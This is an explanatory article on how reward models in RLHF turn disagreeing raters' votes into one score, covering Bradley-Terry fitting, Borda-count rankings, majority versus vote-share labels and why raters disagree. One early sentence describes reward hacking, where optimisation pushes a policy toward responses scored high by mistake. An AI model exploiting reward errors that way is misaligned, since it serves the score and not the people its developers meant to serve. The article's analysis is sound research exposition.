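# Representing Rater Disagreement with Ensemble and Uncertainty-Aware Reward Models

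## How many raters' judgements become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Few people could write a rule for identifying a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most can read two replies and choose the better one. Developers collect many such choices from people called raters (annotators in many papers) and use them to train a second neural network, the reward model. This model gives a response a numerical score, the reward, and can score responses no rater has read. Developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well.

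A standard reward model gives each response one score, although raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual votes behind two datasets of human comparisons. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and they disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair, they disagreed on 24%. Both counts leave out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

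### From comparisons to a trained model

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard recipe in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers to get a starting policy. "Policy" here means the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Second, the starting policy writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, raters mark the one they prefer in each pair, and developers fit the reward model to those marks. Third, in reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

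The last stage needs a brake. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those the raters saw, and optimisation pushes the policy towards responses where the score is high by mistake, a failure that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call reward hacking. The usual brake is a penalty on distance from the starting point. In the form that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give, training maximises

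average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the starting policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. In practice, training adds −β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) to the reward of each sampled response, so a response that has become e (about 2.7) times as likely as it was at the start has its reward reduced by β.

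If the optimisation ran to completion, and the network could represent any distribution at all, the result would have a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive from earlier work:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so when β is small, a response with only a slightly higher reward can end up with most of the probability. Developers do set β low. *RLBFF* (2025), on a training method based on yes-or-no feedback, reports 0.01 as the better of two values tried. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, gives 0.001 for the final stage, and Yin and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments. These values are not strictly comparable, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling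 β.

Best-of-n selection samples n responses to each prompt from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without updating the policy by reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues, who tried values of n up to 64, cite an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of the output from the starting policy. The bound is about 1.8 for n = 16. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the top response's lead makes no difference. If half of a policy's responses are of type A and half are of type B, and every A scores even slightly above every B, best-of-4 returns an A 94% of the time.

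### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices and a reward model outputs numbers, so something has to connect the two. In most RLHF work that is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend on nothing except the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

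The logistic function σ converts the reward gap between two responses into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward one. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. One can derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed reward that is the same for all raters, that each comparison adds fresh random noise to both rewards, and that the rater picks the response with the higher total.

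To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing y⁺ for the response a rater preferred and y⁻ for the other, they minimise the loss

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

summed over all comparisons. A pair adds little to the loss when the preferred response already scores much higher, and a lot when the order is wrong. Because only differences enter, adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the fitted probabilities. That is harmless for a single reward model. It becomes a nuisance once someone wants to compare the scores of several, since each may have settled on a different constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. The term pins down the constant and leaves the gap free.

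### Several votes on one pair

The loss above takes one winner per comparison. When several raters have judged the same pair, developers have three main ways to feed their votes into the loss.

They can take a majority vote and record only the winner. Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent systems do this on purpose, treating the minority votes as noise. Or they can enter each vote as its own training example, so that a pair with three votes for A and two for B appears five times, with conflicting labels. The remaining option is to use the vote share, the fraction of raters who prefer A, as the target. A target of this kind is a soft label, and with p for the vote share and g for the reward gap r(x, A) − r(x, B), the loss on the pair becomes

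−[p log σ(g) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))]

Entering every vote separately is nearly equivalent to using the vote share. The separate losses of m votes sum to exactly m times the expression above, so the only difference is that entering votes separately gives a pair with five raters more weight than a pair with three. Majority labelling differs from both because it replaces p with 1 whenever A wins. Some datasets go further and drop contested pairs before training. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to use the full set of annotations to study them.

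Take a pair on which 60% of raters prefer A. The slope of the vote-share loss with respect to the gap is σ(g) − p, which is zero exactly when σ(g) = 0.6, and solving for g gives

g = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

If 90% prefer A, the same calculation gives ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Anyone who knows the fitted gap can therefore recover the vote share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the general point that minimising the logistic loss brings the predicted win probabilities into line with the win rates in the data. For the 60/40 pair, though, the loss falls only slightly, from 0.693 at a gap of zero to 0.673 at the best gap, whereas overshooting to 2.20 would raise it to 0.98.

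Under majority labels both pairs have the target 1, so the labels no longer distinguish the 60% pair from the 90% pair. The slope of the loss is now σ(g) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.11 at 2.20 and 0.007 at 5. Nothing in the data stops the gap from growing without limit, so training needs another constraint, such as a penalty on large rewards or an early end. *RLBFF* trains its Bradley-Terry reward models for a single pass through the data because they are known to overfit after that.

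Vote shares only partly solve this problem when there are few raters. If 90% of all potential raters would prefer A, four raters drawn at random will all prefer A about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and the target will again be 1.

The arithmetic also assumes a single pair that the network can fit exactly. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score thousands of pairs, then has to judge new ones from their text alone, without any votes. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, once on majority labels and once on every individual vote. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref pairs where the raters had agreed, the average probability that the model gave to its favoured response was 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training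 on all votes. On HelpSteer2 the drop was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.72. With either kind of label, the models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all votes therefore made the models less confident overall but did little to identify the pairs on which raters would disagree.

Even a Bradley-Terry model that fits the data perfectly loses information about how raters disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two responses' scores. A gap of 0.41 could mean that 40% of raters firmly prefer B, or that all raters find the two responses nearly equal and waver between them.

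### Where preference rewards remain in use

Much of the training in mathematics and programming now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of a learned reward. A program compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 relied on such checks in the initial stage and used fine-tuning and preference-based learning at the end to improve the model's language skills.

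Learned rewards are still useful for open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. Yin and colleagues compared two ways of training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same optimiser and number of prompts (5,000). The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after training on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, and to 61.2% after training on chat prompts with a reward model instead. The two trained versions scored almost the same on a standard mathematics test (79.8% and 79.2%). A language model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so the result is indirect evidence about what people would prefer, but the difference is large.

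Developers' reports from 2026 are consistent with this. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an open model from NVIDIA, describes RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable tasks. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a mixed stage in which each sample goes to either a checker or a reward model. NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and distilled it into the final model along with teachers for other skills. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the ways crowd workers help improve its models.

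Several developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that reason in text before giving a verdict. NVIDIA trained the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on human preference data, using a "ground-truth" ranking of each pair to define the correct answer. The one in *Step 3.5 Flash* learns from preference pairs through a logistic loss, compares each new response with a fixed reference response, and passes a Bradley-Terry win rate to the training algorithm. DeepSeek has moved furthest from the older design. For tasks that rules cannot check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional scalar reward model and has the policy itself grade responses using written rubrics, which requires only a small set of human annotations. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models* that generative and rubric-based judges still end in a single verdict.

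### Keeping more than one score

Research on rater disagreement often uses one of two alternatives to the single score. An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. Eisenstein and colleagues use five at a time and combine their scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. A distributional reward model is one network that outputs a probability distribution of scores for a response, for instance as a mean and a variance.

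Ensemble and uncertainty-aware reward models both hold more information than a single score, but most of the time this extra information is discarded before it reaches the policy, because standard reinforcement learning needs one number per response. If six in ten raters prefer A, that split can be lost when someone writes the label, when the reward model generalises to new text, when several scores are combined into one, or when the policy trains on the result. The reward can preserve the split even if the policy doesn't. A reward gap of 0.41 preserves the 60/40 vote share, but a policy that maximises that reward with no penalty will still answer A every time.

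## What a single reward model computes when raters disagree

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a reward model fitted to many raters' votes as a model of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled votes and may match nobody's.

"Average user" is also ambiguous. Suppose each rater gets some value, or utility, from each possible response to a prompt. The average user's favourite might be the response with the highest average utility across raters, the response that most raters rank first, or the response with the highest Borda count. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response drawn at random from the candidates. (The election version, which gives a response one point each time a rater ranks it above another, produces the same order.) These definitions can pick different winners, and Bradley-Terry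 training on pooled votes ranks responses by Borda count.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF. They start from hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model as input. This includes the rater's identity, momentary lapses of judgement, and sometimes the instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a developer who merges the two parts hides the criterion from the reward model.

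A response a has utility u(a, z) when the hidden context is z. The reward model learns only from the vote share p(a, b). If raters always choose the response with the higher utility, p(a, b) is the probability, over random z, that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of candidate responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under those conditions, response a gets a higher score than response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

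The proof extends the calculation for a single pair, where the slope of the loss was σ(g) − p. The score r(a) affects every pair that includes a, so its slope is a sum of such terms, and at the minimum the sum is zero:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every other response c

The right-hand side is a's Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c, including a. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. If some response wins every comparison, no finite score minimises the loss, and Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores,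 which leaves the order unchanged.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates its rediscovery by Bradley and Terry. They also show how it affects the policy. In the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, the higher a response's Borda count, the more training raises its probability relative to its starting value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice its number for half of the raters and zero for the other half, so the average utility still equals the number. But the Borda count falls at 0.8 from about 0.9 to 0.45, and the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

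### Two worked examples

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and most of the users are well off and prefer other content. To put invented numbers on this, let 80% of users lose 1 from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 10. The average effect of mentioning it is

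0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

so users as a whole are better off if the assistant mentions it. But 80% of the votes go to the answer that leaves it out, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of leaving it out. A policy trained on that reward learns to omit the grant. Raising the gain from 10 to 1,000 would not change a single vote.

Omitting the grant would still win if the raters were noisier. If each rater followed a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, those who lose 1 would vote for omission 73% of the time, and those who gain 10 almost never would. Overall, omission would get 58% of the votes.

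With only two responses, the majority's choice always has the higher Borda count. When there is a third, the response with the highest Borda count can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 55 raters rank A above B above C, and 45 rank B above C above A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0 |
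| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A is the majority's first choice and wins a direct vote against either rival, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted score. The fitted gap of 0.53 implies that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. On an isolated pair, the gap matched the vote share exactly, but here the model has only two independent gaps and cannot match all three vote shares. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the fitted scores are those whose predicted vote shares are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often in the data.

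The rankings do not determine whether A or B has the higher average utility. Suppose the 55 who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 45 who prefer B value it at 1 and A at 0. B then averages 0.945 and A averages 0.55. If the 55 still value A at 1 but B at only 0.1, and the 45 still value B at 1 but A at 0.9, A averages 0.955 and B averages 0.505. In both cases, C can take a value that fits the rankings.

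Halpern and colleagues note that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In this example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so a reward model trained on majority labels ranks A first, while one trained on every vote ranks B first. The choice of label therefore determines which response the policy learns to give.

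The choice of which responses to compare also affects the ranking. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 0.20. If the developer draws candidates at random, with A and B equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the draws, even though no rater ranks C first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct a case where raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They analyse direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the argument also applies to RLHF. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicates have a similar effect. A language model that phrases one answer in ten ways adds ten candidates to the pool, which shifts the scores of the other answers.

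The Borda count tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium. Long and short tie for the highest average utility (1.33 each, against 1 for medium), but medium narrowly has the highest Borda count, winning 50.3% of its comparisons. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for Republican, Democratic and other respondents from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. The Borda winner was the third of the four answers, which was no group's favourite, while the weighted average reward favoured "not at all likely". Modestly changing how often each answer served as the alternative in comparisons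 changed the Borda winner.

However, a compromise does not always win. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a model that cannot tell three queries apart and must use the same strategy for all of them. The strategy with the highest total utility is not the best for any single query, and it loses with a Borda total of 3 to a strategy with a total of 4.

All of this assumes that each response's score can vary independently. A real reward model calculates scores from shared parameters, so its ranking can differ from the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank two responses against the raters' unanimous preference, because misranking that pair lets the model fit other pairs better.

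### When pooled votes recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which the Borda order and the average-utility order agree. Each utility is the response's average over raters plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. If the deviations are independent across responses and identically distributed, pooled fitting ranks responses by average utility. The proof also requires that small differences between deviations be possible, as they are with normal and uniform noise. Under these conditions, if one response has a higher average than another, it is at least as likely as the other to beat any third response and more likely than not to beat the other, so its Borda count is higher.

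These conditions fit momentary lapses in attention better than lasting preferences. A rater who likes detail will overrate every long answer, so the deviations are not independent. In the grant example, they are not identically distributed either, because omitting the grant has the same utility for every user, while mentioning it has a utility 2.2 below the average for 80% of users and 8.8 above it for the other 20%.

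Without such conditions, no procedure can recover average utility from votes alone. Suppose two populations compare responses A and B, and everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half of the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is +1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so any algorithm that uses only the votes must give both the same scores and will be wrong about at least one of them, however many votes it has. Numerical ratings would avoid the problem in principle, since a least-squares fit to the utilities converges to their average, but in practice this requires raters to use the scale in the same way.

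People waver more between options they care little about, so their inconsistency carries information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues point out that many repeated comparisons from one rater would reveal that rater's utilities, up to a constant. But pooled data may contain only one vote per rater, with no record of who cast it, so this information is lost.

They calculate how much average utility can be lost this way. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and let each rater prefer one response to another with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), where a larger η means more consistent choices. With one comparison per rater, every method has some population on which the best achievable average utility is at least (η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)) times what the method delivers. At η = 5, where a rater picks the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time,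 that factor is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. For standard RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst-case factor is at least about twice as large when η is large. An ordinary population might lose far less than these worst cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the mix of rater types if they are recorded as coming from the same person.

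### Why raters gain from misreporting

Voters can gain by lying under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this known weakness also applies to reward models. In the three-response example, B wins even though 55 raters prefer A. If 36 of those raters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just under A's 0.55, so A wins.

Changing the method may not remove the incentive to misreport, and methods that do remove it can greatly reduce the raters' average utility. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two RLHF methods designed for diverse raters and finds that both reward misreporting. With one of them, a single rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. If a method always makes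 honesty a rater's best strategy, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, it must either obey one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. With k raters, it can therefore achieve as little as 1/k of the best average utility. Under extra assumptions about the available policies, a method based on medians makes honesty nearly optimal.

The proofs concern incentives and do not estimate how often raters lie. A contractor who cannot see anyone else's votes would struggle to work out which lie would benefit them, though an organised group might manage it.

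### Reward gaps on agreed and contested pairs

The theorem does not cover how a trained network generalises to pairs it has not seen. Many datasets have only two responses for each prompt, and the Borda order is then the majority order. Any further mixing of opinions in these datasets happens through the network's generalisation from one prompt to another.

The most direct evidence is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that compared majority labels with individual votes. They sorted the test pairs by how raters voted. On "agreed" pairs, no rater opposed the majority's choice. On "tied" pairs, most raters called the responses equal. On "contested" pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference. "Strongly contested" pairs are the contested pairs on which some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly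 preferred the other.

For Bradley-Terry models, the table shows the average probability the model gave to the response it favoured, so 0.5 is the minimum. For HelpSteer2, where raters scored each response from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues also trained regression models to predict those scores. The columns for the regression models show the average gap in points.

| Dataset and type of pair | Pairs | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Bradley-Terry, every vote | Regression, majority labels | Regression, every vote |
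|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, agreed | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 | – | – |
| MultiPref, tied | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 | – | – |
| MultiPref, contested | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 | – | – |
| MultiPref, strongly contested | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 | – | – |
| MultiPref, all | 500 | 0.762 | 0.647 | – | – |
| HelpSteer2, agreed | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| HelpSteer2, tied | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
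| HelpSteer2, contested | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| HelpSteer2, strongly contested | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| HelpSteer2, all | 576 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.565 |

The vote share is 0.75 when four raters split three to one and 0.5 when they split evenly, so a model that had learned the vote shares would be much less confident on contested pairs than on unanimous ones. Training on every vote produced almost no such difference on MultiPref and only a small one on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref models and both regression models were more confident on strongly contested pairs than on agreed ones, although with 74 and 69 pairs these differences could be due to chance. Responses that provoke strong disagreement may also differ more in their text, which gives a model more to score.

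In every column, the tied pairs have the smallest gap, so the models could partly recognise when two responses were of similar quality.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small gap identifies strongly contested pairs, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Their Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49 across both datasets and both kinds of label. Neither did two larger ready-made reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. The same paper proposes reward models that predict a distribution of scores, partly to detect such pairs.

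Even if a reward model reproduced every vote share perfectly, its scores would not distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones, because both can produce a reward gap of zero. If everyone is indifferent, either response satisfies everyone, but if half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, either response disappoints half of the raters.

Raters' original answers sometimes show whether they were indifferent or disagreed with each other. In MultiPref, raters can mark a tie, so indifferent raters could answer "tie" while divided raters picked winners. But Bradley-Terry targets usually count a tie as half a vote for each response, so four ties produce the same target as two votes for A and two for B.

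## Value disagreement, rater error and lack of data

Suppose four raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and two prefer A while two prefer B. This may be value disagreement, which covers matters of taste as well as morals. The raters would then want different things from a reply, and neither more careful reading nor more raters would change that. Part of the split may instead be rater error, if one of them skimmed the replies or clicked the wrong button. The split could also come from a lack of data, if 80% of all potential raters prefer A and these four happen to include two of the rest.

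The right response to rater disagreement depends on its cause. A developer who wants to serve a divided public has reason to preserve value disagreement in the reward. Rater error should be corrected with clearer instructions or by giving careless raters less weight, and a lack of data should be addressed by collecting more judgements. A developer who mistakes value disagreement for a lack of data will pay for more judgements without changing the split, while treating it as error removes the minority's judgements from the training data.

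The reward model may also have seen too few prompts of some type to predict how people would vote on them, even if every training pair came with hundreds of votes. Researchers call the uncertainty caused by too few votes or too few prompts epistemic, meaning that it shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Value disagreement and random error are both aleatoric in this sense, so these two terms do not separate the disagreement a developer may want to keep from the mistakes.

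### Why raters disagreed in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. To find out why, they read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 from each dataset to see how well they agreed. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

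| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
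| Errors | Mistakes or made-up content in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, raters had to choose between a 356-word reply and a 53-word reply to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Much of the remaining disagreement is also about style, and little is about morals or politics. Moral or political disputes would mostly fall under refusals, which are more common in MultiPref, where some prompts come from Anthropic's data on harmful requests. A developer could deal with many of the style disputes by letting users choose a length or format.

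Disagreement over underspecified prompts doesn't fit neatly under value disagreement, rater error or lack of data. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Attentive raters with identical values could still make different guesses about what the user wanted, and asking the user to clarify would resolve the disagreement.

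The "errors" row refers to errors in the replies, which raters can miss or weigh differently, and not to carelessness by the raters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes, and they estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of these disagreements. The coding shows that raters could reasonably disagree about most contested pairs, but it can't show that the same raters would vote the same way again.

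The figures are also rough. Counting only exact matches on the full set of causes, the coders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was 0.68 and 0.62 on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap. With 100 pairs per dataset, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, and the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance.

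### Asking the same rater twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many votes express no preference. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some raters have no opinion and answer because they have to. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording or the order of the replies brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no opinion, and improving the questions that lead raters to make up a preference on the spot. They would use methods that preserve disagreement only for preferences that stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

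Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors did not cancel out over many raters, as random errors would tend to, in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may have occurred because removing raters also changes whose views the panel includes.

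One vote per rater cannot separate error from lasting disagreement, however many raters there are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this with a simple model. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let m be the average vote that a given rater would cast if asked the same question many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m over raters, which fixes the vote share at (1 + μ)/2;
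- τ, the variance of m between raters, which measures persistent disagreement;
- α, the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it.

The model assumes that a rater who would have answered "neither" flips a coin when forced to choose. Anonymous votes then determine μ but only limit the other two. When 60% of votes go to A, μ is 0.2 and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. An even split could come from raters who all waver, from two equal groups that consistently choose opposite answers, or from raters who have no preference and guess.

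A second vote from the same rater supplies the missing information about τ:

(chance that two different raters disagree) − (chance that one rater contradicts their own earlier vote) = τ/2

For example, suppose half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two raters drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, while a single rater contradicts themselves 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The gap is 0.32, so τ is 0.64. If every rater flipped a coin, both rates would be 50% and τ would be zero. The identity requires a rater's two votes to be independent given the rater's type, so raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will make τ look too large.

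A "neither" button measures α directly. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that uses both α and τ. If α is high, the system should ask for more information or abstain. Otherwise, it should personalise when τ is high and average the votes when τ is low. They tested the rule on synthetic questions with matching vote shares, where single votes were little better than chance for choosing the right action. Adding only repeat votes or only a "neither" option still left two of the three actions mixed up, but adding both reliably recovered all three. The tests involved no human raters and simulated 512 ordinary votes per question, while MultiPref has four per pair.

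Consistency is an imperfect guide to whether raters disagree about values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own answers next month, so τ will be high, but a clearer definition might resolve their disagreement. People can also answer inconsistently without being careless. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as holding several priorities that can conflict, with no overall ranking of them.

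Developers who cannot collect repeat votes sometimes have ratings of how strong each preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether these ratings are informative on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2 with over 40,000 human-annotated samples, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The test withheld one rater's vote and kept only cases where all the remaining raters favoured the same response. The withheld rater agreed more often when the others' preferences were stronger, with agreement reaching 100% in the middle and top strength groups. Because the test excluded pairs that split the remaining raters, it provides little evidence about whether preference strength can separate error from value disagreement on contested pairs.

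Higher agreement also doesn't prove that a correction worked. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people labelled video clips with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the labels more consistent between people and cut the average labelling time by 23%. The variety of event labels barely changed, so the researchers think the suggestions mostly removed arbitrary differences in where people marked the start and end of events. If the variety had also fallen, the greater consistency could have meant that people were copying the AI's judgement.

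### What four votes can establish

Even if raters made no mistakes, a few votes would be weak evidence of how a population divides. Four raters voting independently split 2–2 with probability 6 × 0.5⁴ = 0.375 if the population is evenly divided, and 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 0.154 if 80% prefer A.

| Result of four votes | Evenly divided population | 80/20 population |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, either way | 0.125 | 0.411 |
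| 3–1, either way | 0.500 | 0.435 |
| 2–2 | 0.375 | 0.154 |

A 2–2 result is therefore only 2.4 times as likely when the population is evenly divided as when it is split 80/20. If a dataset had three 80/20 pairs for every evenly divided one, 55% of its 2–2 results would come from the 80/20 pairs. A 3–1 result barely distinguishes the two cases, and one in eight evenly divided pairs gets a unanimous result.

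With twenty votes, a 10–10 result would be about 87 times as likely from an evenly divided population as from an 80/20 one, but buying twenty votes for every pair is expensive. A reward model can in principle learn instead from thousands of pairs that a certain type of prompt tends to divide people. The Bradley-Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained on individual votes did not learn this.

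Sparse votes also affect whether to train on vote shares or individual votes, although the two are nearly equivalent in theory. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared them on images that many people had labelled. When the experimenters kept only a few labels per image, models trained on individual labels tended to predict the full spread of human answers better than models trained on the observed shares. The sparseness was artificial and the task was image recognition, so the result may not carry over to preference data.

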